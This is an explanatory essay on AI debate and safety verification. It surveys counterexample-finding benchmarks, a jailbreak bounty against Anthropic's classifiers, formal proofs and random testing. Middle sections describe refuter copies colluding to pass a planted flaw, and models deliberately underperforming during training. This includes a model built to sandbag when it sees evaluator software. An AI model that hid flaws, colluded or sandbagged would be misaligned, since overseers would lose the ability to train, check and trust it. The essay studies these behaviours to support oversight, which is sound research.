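*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters give machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every detail, and debate only claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For the door, they would prove claims about the code and debate the officer's judgements. This division doesn't settle the hash door case. The door's code is open to everyone, so the bound on black-box questions doesn't apply, but working back from the constant c to a bad request is still infeasible.

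## How often do AI systems find counterexamples and report them?

A refuter that knows where programmers usually go wrong doesn't have to search blindly, but only experiments can show how often its guesses succeed.

The find rate r can be low because the refuter misses flaws or because it doesn't report the ones it finds. Most experiments can't be used to distinguish these causes, because the record is the same whether a model withheld a counterexample or never found one. In the software tests below, the models had to report flaws to score and had no obvious reason to hide any, so the results mostly reflect how well they search.

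### Breaking programs that are almost right

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task very close to the refuter's. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 wrong programs that people submitted to programming contests on the website Codeforces, each for a different problem. A model receives the problem and the wrong program, and has to write a script that produces an input on which the program fails. A computer then runs the wrong program and a correct one on that input and compares the outputs.

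| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs broken by prompting alone | Programs broken with code runs and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

Even when o3-mini was shown a correct program next to the wrong one, it found counterexamples to only 9.3% of the wrong programs. When a refuter finds counterexamples this rarely, its failure to report one is almost no evidence that an output is safe.

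The gap between solving and refuting comes partly from how the researchers chose the programs. They estimated the solving figures from the models' contest ratings, for all the problems, whether or not the mistakes were easy to find. For the wrong programs, they preferred ones that had passed every official test until another contestant broke them, and they excluded 58 that random inputs could break within a minute. If those 58 had been kept and o3-mini had broken them all, its best score without seeing a correct program would have been about 23%, not 8.9%. But selection doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1, which could solve nearly seven times as many problems as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was only slightly better at breaking programs.

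The models struggled partly because they usually didn't know the right output. When the researchers told them to search with random inputs, each model had to write its own slow but simple solution to compare against. On average, 35% of these searches ended with an input that wasn't a counterexample, mostly because the model's own solution was wrong. The door program's refuter has an easier task, since it can run the safety check S on any request. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1% when the researchers gave it a similar advantage by letting it test its random inputs against a correct program.

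REFUTE also excludes 21 programs whose writers had planted a flaw on purpose, apparently as bait for contestants who earn points by breaking other people's programs. Each program gave a wrong answer only when one particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. The lines that caused this were easy to spot, like a line in the door program that grants access to one number. Because REFUTE excludes these programs, it doesn't measure how well models find flaws that a defender has tried to hide.

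The models in the table date from January 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. Researchers have since built systems specifically to find counterexamples. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads an incorrect contest program and looks for corner cases where that program's logic fails. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) applies the idea to undergraduate mathematics, with counterexamples written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An earlier mathematical benchmark used ordinary prose, which made proposed counterexamples hard to check.

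### Planted flaws and natural ones

Calculating a find rate requires knowing how many flaws there were. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. Competitors built systems to find and patch the flaws, and earned points for proving that a flaw existed. *SoK* (2026) describes these systems as fully autonomous. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the August 2025 final together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%. In the semifinal a year earlier, competitors found 22 planted flaws, or 37% (DARPA, 2024).

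Even here, DARPA got the denominator wrong at first. It announced 70 planted flaws, which put the rate at 77%, and later corrected the number to 63.

With a find rate of 86%, a 10% risk of a flaw would fall to about 1.5% if no counterexample were reported. But the 86% combines the work of seven systems, and the organisers were setting a test, not trying to hide a flaw from every competitor.

The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These are more impressive in one way, since they were mistakes in real software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities after the contest, up to March 2026, while DARPA paid them to examine important software. We can't calculate a find rate from either number, because nobody knows how many other flaws were in the contest's 54 million lines of code or in the software examined afterward.

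In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) also looked for natural flaws. In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. In this study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 chose the properties itself by reading the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages. For example, the agent found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returns a negative number, which it should never do. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

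The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. Two of the researchers checked 50 reports, drawn at random from the 80% that an AI grader had scored highest. They judged 28 to be valid bugs and 16 to be worth reporting to the maintainers. This measures how often the agent's reports were right, but not how many bugs it missed.

The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which reports were valid. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A failing test proves that the code violates the stated property, but somebody still has to decide whether the code was meant to satisfy it. For example, the agent reported that a function that computes the date of Easter sometimes returns a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. In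 the debate over the door program, the company avoids such disputes by fixing S in advance.

### What old software shows about silence

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the web. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited its source code for two months and found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) describes another, found with the help of AI. This vulnerability must already have been there during the audit, but the auditors may never have looked at the code containing it, since the budget covered only the most critical components (The PHP Foundation, *PHP Core Security Audit Results*, 2025). A lack of reported vulnerabilities is therefore evidence only about the parts of a program that someone has searched.

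Two more serious flaws became public in October 2026. They let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) put the share of affected websites at 70%. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws some weeks later, using its own tool along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the same OpenAI model. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than which model it used. It also warned that no model can yet find every bug from a simple prompt.

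When two teams search the same code, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%, so if it found about 60% of all flaws, the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50, of which 12 are still undiscovered. This works only if the second team is no more likely to find the flaws the first team found than the ones it missed. Teams that use the same model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Both teams that found the PHP flaws had used GPT-5.6 Sol, and two flaws are far too few for this calculation.

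### Three thousand hours without a bypass

A claim about a language model gave a clearer example of misleading silence. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard in which separate models screen what users send to Claude and what it replies. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal bypass, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to every question on a list of forbidden ones. The claim that no universal bypass exists is a universal safety claim, so one working bypass refutes it.

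| | Bounty programme | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype | Updated version |
| Length | Two months | One week, February 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal bypasses found | None | One |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public test. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal bypass and another had used a borderline one.

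The bounty programme's 3,000 hours without a bypass are only limited evidence that bypasses were rare. If people find bypasses at a steady average rate, finding none in 3,000 hours is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of one per 1,000 hours. At the public test's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the programme would have had a 44% chance of finding none. The steady rate is a simplification, and the four successes within two days fit it poorly.

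The two tests also differed in ways that could explain the result. The updated version was cheaper to run and refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have had a weakness that the prototype lacked. Participants in the public test also had an automatic grader that immediately showed them how close they were, whereas a real attacker would have to try using an answer to find out whether it was any good. Even so, it would have been wrong to generalize from the first result to the safeguard as a whole, because that result applied only to one version, one group of searchers and one set of conditions.

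### When does it pay to speak?

A refuter that has found something still has to send it. Let winning be worth 1, let a rejected counterexample cost the refuter c, and let passing be worth b. If the refuter thinks the judge will accept its input with probability q, it expects q − (1 − q)c from sending it. Sending is better than passing when

q > (b + c) / (1 + c).

In the one-move debate, the refuter loses whether it passes or sends an input that is rejected, so b and c are both 0 and it does better to send an input with even a slight chance of being accepted than to pass. With c = 1, the refuter should send an input only if it is more than 50% sure the input will be accepted, and with c = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure.

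The company has no reason to punish false alarms about the door program, because rejecting one takes a single run. A penalty would do little harm either, since the refuter can run S itself before it reports. Where a person has to check each report, false alarms take up that person's time and the refuter can't be certain of the verdict, so a penalty will suppress some real counterexamples too. When Maaz and colleagues looked only at the 21 Python reports with a perfect score under a stricter grading scheme, 18 were valid. But if their random sample was typical, the better-scoring 80% of all the reports contained about 440 valid bugs, so a penalty harsh enough to leave only those 21 reports would have hidden more than 400 real bugs to spare the maintainers a few hundred false alarms.

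Rewarding the refuter for passing is riskier. The company might want to reward it for passing when a program is safe, but it can't tell that case from a missed flaw, so it would reward missed flaws too. If the reward for passing is as large as the reward for winning, the refuter has no incentive to report a counterexample.

Searching also has a cost. Suppose a full search would expose a flaw half the time. If 10% of programs are flawed, searching is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5% of the prize. If 0.1% are flawed, the limit is 0.05%. The refuter therefore has less incentive to search as the defender improves, and the remaining flaws are likely to be harder to find. The company can restore the incentive by secretly planting flaws in some of the programs, so that searches win the prize more often.

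The same calculation applies to human searchers. Anthropic's bounty programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. If one participant had won the full amount, it would have come to about $5 for each hour that all the participants together spent searching.

A developer can give an AI refuter a large computing budget without paying it wages, but it is much harder to confirm that the refuter used that budget to try to win.

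### Two copies on opposite sides

Debaters collude if they work together against the judge. In the door example, the defender plants a flaw, the refuter sees it and passes, and the company installs the program. They don't need to exchange messages, since copies of one model may each work out what the other will do.

Debate scoring appears at first to discourage collusion, because no agreement can raise both scores and a refuter that withholds a valid counterexample gives up a certain win.

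But the refuter may gain something from outside the debate. If both copies want the flawed program installed, the refuter benefits from passing, and b includes that benefit. Once b exceeds 1, the refuter passes even when it is sure of its counterexample. If one model plays both sides and cares about its combined score, that score is the same whoever wins, so even a small outside benefit is enough to make it pass.

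None of the searches described above tested for this. DARPA's systems had no stake in the flaws that the organisers planted, and the models that searched Python packages or PHP had no stake in that code. The results show what models can find when they have no known reason to protect the code's author.

There is better evidence that models are lenient towards similar models without having agreed to be. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, because better models resemble good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B,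 passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

This could happen without favouritism, because a judge that would have made the same mistake can't notice it. A refuter that is a copy of the defender can't notice the defender's honest mistakes either. Running S on the request keeps the verdict fair, but someone has to suspect the program before there is a request to run it on.

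### Failing on purpose during training

In principle, training should stop a refuter from withholding valid counterexamples, because it scores higher for sending one than for passing. Developers would train debaters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

But training can reinforce only behavior the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study models that exploit this by deliberately avoiding answers that would score well. They call this exploration hacking and list debate among the safety methods it could undermine.

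The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the scores. If all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. A refuter that knows a bad request but sends it in only 1% of its attempts will send it at least once in about 8% of groups of eight, which is enough to learn from over a long training run. If it sends the request once in a billion attempts, training will probably never include a win. An honest refuter that can't find the flaw gets the same scores, zero on every attempt.

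Jang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to build models that behave this way. One of them normally wrote code that passed about 65% of tests. When the task included a line that loads UK AISI's testing software, its code still ran without errors but passed only about 20%. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code did not restore the hidden ability in the most thoroughly trained version, but it restored much of it in a less thoroughly trained one.

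How well a model resisted training also depended on how it failed. On multiple-choice questions about biology, a model that gave varied wrong answers occasionally hit a right one, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. A model that always chose the shortest answer didn't improve. Training was harder to resist on tasks marked by several tests than on multiple-choice questions, because failed attempts can still differ in how many tests they pass. The one-move debate rewards the refuter only for winning, so it is probably one of the easier settings in which to hide an ability. Rewarding partial progress would help, but a refuter can't make partial progress on a flaw like the hash door.

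These models underperformed because the researchers had trained them to. To see whether ordinary models would do the same, the team gave 12 leading models difficult biology questions, along with files describing a training process that the models had a motive to resist. No training took place. An AI classifier labelled 17.9% of the responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information and 23.3% when they contained the most. Many models reasoned about the training but then answered honestly. The behaviour was rare when the models learned only that they were in training, and learned it from their opening instructions instead of the files. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason this way but have little natural tendency to act on it.

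They could also detect and undo the behaviour in the models they had built. A second AI that read the code and the short justification could distinguish deliberate failures from the work of weaker models. Adding a little random noise to a model's weights sometimes raised its score, which wouldn't happen if the model were doing its best. About 100 steps of training on correct example answers fully restored the coding ability. However, these models reasoned openly about failing on purpose, and a more capable model might not.

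The last remedy suits a refuter if the company has programs with known flaws, because the company can then train the refuter directly on the right requests instead of waiting for it to try them. But the refuter might learn to report the kinds of flaws that appear in training and still withhold others. This is a concern because the coding model behaved well or badly depending on a single line in the task.

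### How much does another refuter add?

One refuter may miss a flaw or hide it, so the company can ask several. As with repeated runs of one refuter, the benefit depends on whether the refuters fail on the same flaws. The probability that k refuters with find rate r all miss a flaw is (1 − r)^k if their failures are independent, but 1 − r if they all fail on the same flaws.

Real refuters fall somewhere between these two cases. The middle column below assumes that one flaw in five is invisible to all of them, and that each independently finds 62.5% of the rest. In every column, each refuter finds 50% of all flaws on its own.

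| Refuters | All miss, if independent | All miss, if they share a blind spot | All miss, if identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 21% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 50% |

If the refuters share a blind spot, the first few help a lot and later ones hardly help. The company can't see the 20% floor from the results, because no refuter reports the flaws in the blind spot.

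To measure how far models share their mistakes, researchers have to allow for the agreement that comes from being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and fail independently will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. An existing measure, error consistency, compares the observed overlap c_obs with this expected overlap c_exp, here 82%:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

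κ is 0 when the models fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. If two refuters each miss a flaw with probability m, both miss it with probability m² + κm(1 − m). When m is 10%, adding a second refuter lowers the chance that a flaw is missed to 1% if κ is 0, but only to 5.5% if κ is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend holds for refuters, replacing two refuters with better ones will raise both r and κ, so the second refuter will add less than expected from the increase in r alone.

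Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with a simpler method. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models also made similar errors when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

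The 60% figure can't go into the formula for refuters, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens. Answering exam questions also differs greatly from searching for flaws. A model that picks a wrong answer has usually been misled, whereas a refuter can miss a flaw because it ran out of time, in which case a second attempt may succeed.

The DARPA final gives a rough idea of how well several refuters do on real code. According to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, the second-placed system found 28 flaws, at most 44% of the planted ones. Seven independent systems of that quality would have found about 98%, but the actual seven found 86%. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because some of the other systems may have been much weaker. The group still found nearly twice as many planted flaws as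 the second-placed system.

Changing the search method can add as many counterexamples as changing the model. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, o3-mini scored no better overall when told to search with random inputs, but it found counterexamples for a largely different set of programs. These included 6% of the benchmark that it had missed with every earlier approach. Showing it the correct solution had added only 3%.

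## What can support the claim when no counterexample is found?

If refuters find no counterexample, the program may still be unsafe, no matter how hard they searched. The company can also look for support that doesn't depend on a search, such as a proof that covers every request or random tests that put an upper bound on how often the program is likely to fail.

### A proof that a weak judge can check

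In a machine-checked proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A proof checker is a program that tests each line against those rules. The judge only has to run the checker and doesn't need to understand why the proof works.

Suppose the door program looks up the credential, opens the door if the lookup returns "valid", and otherwise keeps it shut. To prove it safe, take any request x. If the door opens, the lookup must have returned "valid" for x. The safety check S does the same lookup, so S(y, x) = 1. The argument is the same for every x, so these few lines cover all 2^64 requests. A proof about a loop also needs an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass, such as "the program has read at most eight bytes of the request".

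In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing such proofs one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A valid proof, like a valid counterexample, is therefore just as good if its author is hostile. The company still has to trust the checker and the description of the machine that runs the program, and make sure that the proved statement is the one it cares about.

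In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this method to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned such tests into universal claims, and Claude proved 239 of them. Each claim is that, for every one of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

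The proofs assume that the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other kinds of bugs. A program that controls a door could let everybody in without ever crashing, and still have a valid proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that the proofs don't cover problems with multiple threads, dynamic linking or faulty hardware.

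Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers only the repaired version, so it doesn't help people who still run the old one. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that it couldn't prove safe. A failed proof attempt is as inconclusive as a refuter's failure to find a counterexample, since the program may have a flaw or may just be hard to prove safe.

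### What the proofs cost

Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they cover. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler whose correctness proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET, a typical one has 600,000 lines for 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. People won't read these proofs and don't need to. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, while the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks.

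People still need to read the statement of the claim and the model of the machine. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that the checker does not verify. The company would have to review only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines are still a lot to review, and a mistake in them could make the whole proof irrelevant.

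Such mistakes happen. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it had teamed up with a partner to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation website, says the work established strong security properties for parts of the system, but describes gaps that were found only later.

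A specification can also be tested. For one part of its project, Anthropic had Claude write an interpreter for a subset of Python and prove that it follows a formal description of the language. The team ran 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, and 99.95% gave the same result. The other 850 or so involved known edge cases. The link between the proof and the software people use therefore still rests partly on random testing.

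### Why some true claims have short proofs

Someone who writes a program to be understood usually has a reason to believe that it works, and a proof is that reason written out in full. Having such a reason matters much more than the number of cases. Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2, covers infinitely many cases, and a single counterexample would refute it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, compared with 129 pages for Andrew Wiles's original proof.

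Other programs are safe by luck, like the hash door when its randomly chosen constant matches no request. No known method proves this without checking nearly all 2^256 requests. Unless NP equals co-NP, every proof format lacks short proofs for some true claims.

For software, the company can often avoid these cases because it needs only one program that does the job and has a proof of safety. It can require the AI to deliver a proof with the code and reject any code without one. The AI would then have to drop the hash comparison. This approach is harder when the author can't freely redesign the output, or when safety depends on the security officer's judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula.

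The length of a proof also depends on the rules that the checker allows. A well-known example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes without two of them sharing. It can be written as a logical formula with a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, and the claim is then that no setting of the variables satisfies all the formula's conditions. For 20 pigeons and 19 holes, there are about 4 × 10^25 ways to assign a hole to each pigeon.

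In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the number of steps needed to prove this claim in resolution grows exponentially with n. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which lets you conclude "A or B" from "A or v" and "B or not v". Many automatic solvers for logical formulas reason this way, so they get stuck on this claim even though a child can see that it is true.

With richer rules, the proof is short. If n + 1 pigeons did fit into n holes, we could remove the last pigeon and move any pigeon still in the last hole to the hole just freed, so n pigeons would fit into n − 1 holes. Repeating this would eventually leave two pigeons in one hole without sharing it, which is impossible. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that a checker can follow this argument in polynomially many steps if it lets the author define new variables for the rearranged pigeons. So a claim whose proof is too long for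 one checker to ever finish reading may have a short proof under another checker's rules.

Sometimes nobody knows a short proof in any proof system. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. A single colouring proves the first part. The second part is a claim about all 2^7825 colourings, and their computer-generated proof of it took up about 200 terabytes. That is tiny compared with a list of all the colourings, but far too large for a person to learn from.

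### Can a tool verify a neural network?

A neural network's weights are set by training, so there is usually no author whose reasons could be written down as a proof. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a tool that tries to prove claims about a network directly from its weights. They studied networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One claim was that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no danger" stays within a fixed limit.

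These networks consist of units that output 0 when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If each unit were fixed to one of these two cases, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But with 300 units, there are up to 2^300 combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks such a rule is NP-complete, so confirming that none does is a co-NP problem, as it is for the door program. Reluplex works on the aircraft networks because it splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

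Newer tools first calculate limits on what each unit can output over the whole set of inputs. Many units then turn out to have only one possible case, and the tool splits the others into cases until it proves the claim, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. A tool called α,β-CROWN had the highest score in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, every year from 2021 to 2025.

The competition's networks are much larger than the ones Reluplex handled, which had about 13,000 weights each. The largest, an image classifier, has about 138 million. However, claims about image classifiers are usually narrow. A typical claim is that the network will still give one particular photograph the same label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Proving this for one photograph doesn't prove it for any other. The competition has also included transformers, the type of network behind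 language models, but these had fewer than 100,000 weights.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 1,200 times as many as that image classifier. Even a tool that could handle this size would need a formula for the property it is meant to prove, and that formula is harder to write for "the answer contains no harmful advice" than for "the label stays the same". The developer could train a second network to recognise harmful advice and use it as S, but that network's mistakes would then carry over into the proof.

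Rounding can also invalidate a verifier's result. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round at each step. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this difference to construct inputs that caused errors in networks that a verifier had certified as robust.

### Three million tests without a failure

Random testing works for programs and networks of any size, because the tester never has to look inside. Suppose a program fails on a fraction q of requests and the company draws N requests at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − q)^N. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any q for which this chance is below 5%. Since

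(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−qN) and e^(−3) ≈ 0.05,

the limit is about 3/N. To show that fewer than one request in a million fails, the company needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. Fixing the program and running the same tests again doesn't bring it back down, because the programmer has now adjusted the program to pass those tests. The company has to draw new ones.

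The door program can run three million times in a fraction of a second. If the security officer has to spend two minutes judging each run, that takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

The limit gives almost no protection against an intruder, because it applies to an average over random requests. A program with one bad request in 2^64 is far below the limit, but an intruder who knows that request can still get in.

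Even when nobody chooses the input, passing tests is only limited evidence that a program will keep succeeding. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, then after N successful tests, the chance that the next N uses all succeed is about 50%. Three million successful tests are therefore weak evidence that a program will handle three billion requests without failing. The evidence is even weaker if the real requests differ from the test requests, as real fires may differ from simulated ones.

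### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians believe many things they can't prove. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, but it would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of them for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the principle into a precise conjecture about universal claims.

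The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits so that the input can always be worked out from the output. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit that behaves randomly is extremely unlikely to have this property. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is about 10^−445. In general, the chance that such a circuit has property P is about e^(−2^n).

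Some circuits do have the property, though. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since zeros at the end become ones. The conjecture says that there is always some such reason, and that a fast algorithm can check it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
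- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Like a universal safety claim, property P is refuted by one bad input. Deciding whether a circuit has P is also as hard as any problem in co-NP, because any formula with n variables can be turned into a circuit that has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The circuit reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. If x makes the formula true, the circuit changes nothing, and otherwise it flips every bit of z. An input ending in n zeros therefore gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when x makes the formula true. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP. Because V is allowed some mistakes, the conjecture is much weaker and could be true even if NP and co-NP differ.

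Those mistakes matter a lot for safety. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. On average, one combination of the middle bits will produce a counterexample, so the chance that there is none is about 37%. V has to accept the circuits that have the property by luck. As far as anyone can tell, the others look the same, so V will probably accept them too. In that case, about 63% of the circuits of this type that it accepts will have a counterexample. The odds are the same as for the hash door with a coin-tossed constant. An argument about structure can show that a flaw, or the absence of one, would be unsurprising, but for the door the company needs to know whether there is a flaw.

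The 99% also refers to random circuits, and an AI trying to hide a flaw won't submit a random one. The conjecture doesn't guarantee that V would reject a circuit designed to look safe. V's guarantee shares this weakness with random testing.

The conjecture remains open. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The center also says it might revise the wording if someone found a trivial verifier. It had already dropped an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because V could have satisfied that version by trying a few inputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, posted in March 2025, proves that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger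 versions.

The centre wants such arguments to explain why trained networks behave as they do, and then to estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in tests. It has since moved on to a more concrete goal, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *Competing with sampling* calls a partly formal version of the belief behind this goal the "matching sampling principle". Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says this principle has led to a series of concrete technical problems. The company can't yet buy a tool based on this work.

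| Support | What it establishes | Main cost | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds on every input, in a model of the machine | Writing the proof, and reviewing the statement and the model | Properties without a formula, and true claims without a feasible proof |
| Neural network verification | The output stays within limits for every input in a stated region | Computation that can grow exponentially with the number of units | Large networks, and properties such as "gives no harmful advice" |
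| N random tests without a failure | The failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence | N correct verdicts from S | Inputs that somebody chooses, or that differ from the tests |
| Heuristic argument | The structure of the program makes the claim plausible | Unknown, since no suitable verifier exists yet | Flaws that fit the structure just as well |

### Settling for a low error rate

When none of this is enough to support "never fails", a developer can try to defend a weaker claim. Buhl and colleagues do this in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, then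 returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

The argument that this agent is safe has four key claims:

1. Debate training has brought the system close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use, because the developers keep training the system on the questions it meets.
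4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Evidence for the first claim is scarce. When a score stops rising, both debaters may be playing well, or one may be avoiding certain moves on purpose. One proposed test is to freeze the first debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees of this kind.

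To establish the second claim with the 3/N rule, the developers would have to check a few thousand papers and know which were right, but they are using debate because they often can't tell. The sketch therefore compares the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counterargument to the end and asks people to judge each final point. This would be far too much work to carry out. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, which requires stable arguments. They would also have to show that the procedure is usually right. It could go wrong if, for example, an argument used one word in two senses in different branches, because judges who saw only the final points might never notice.

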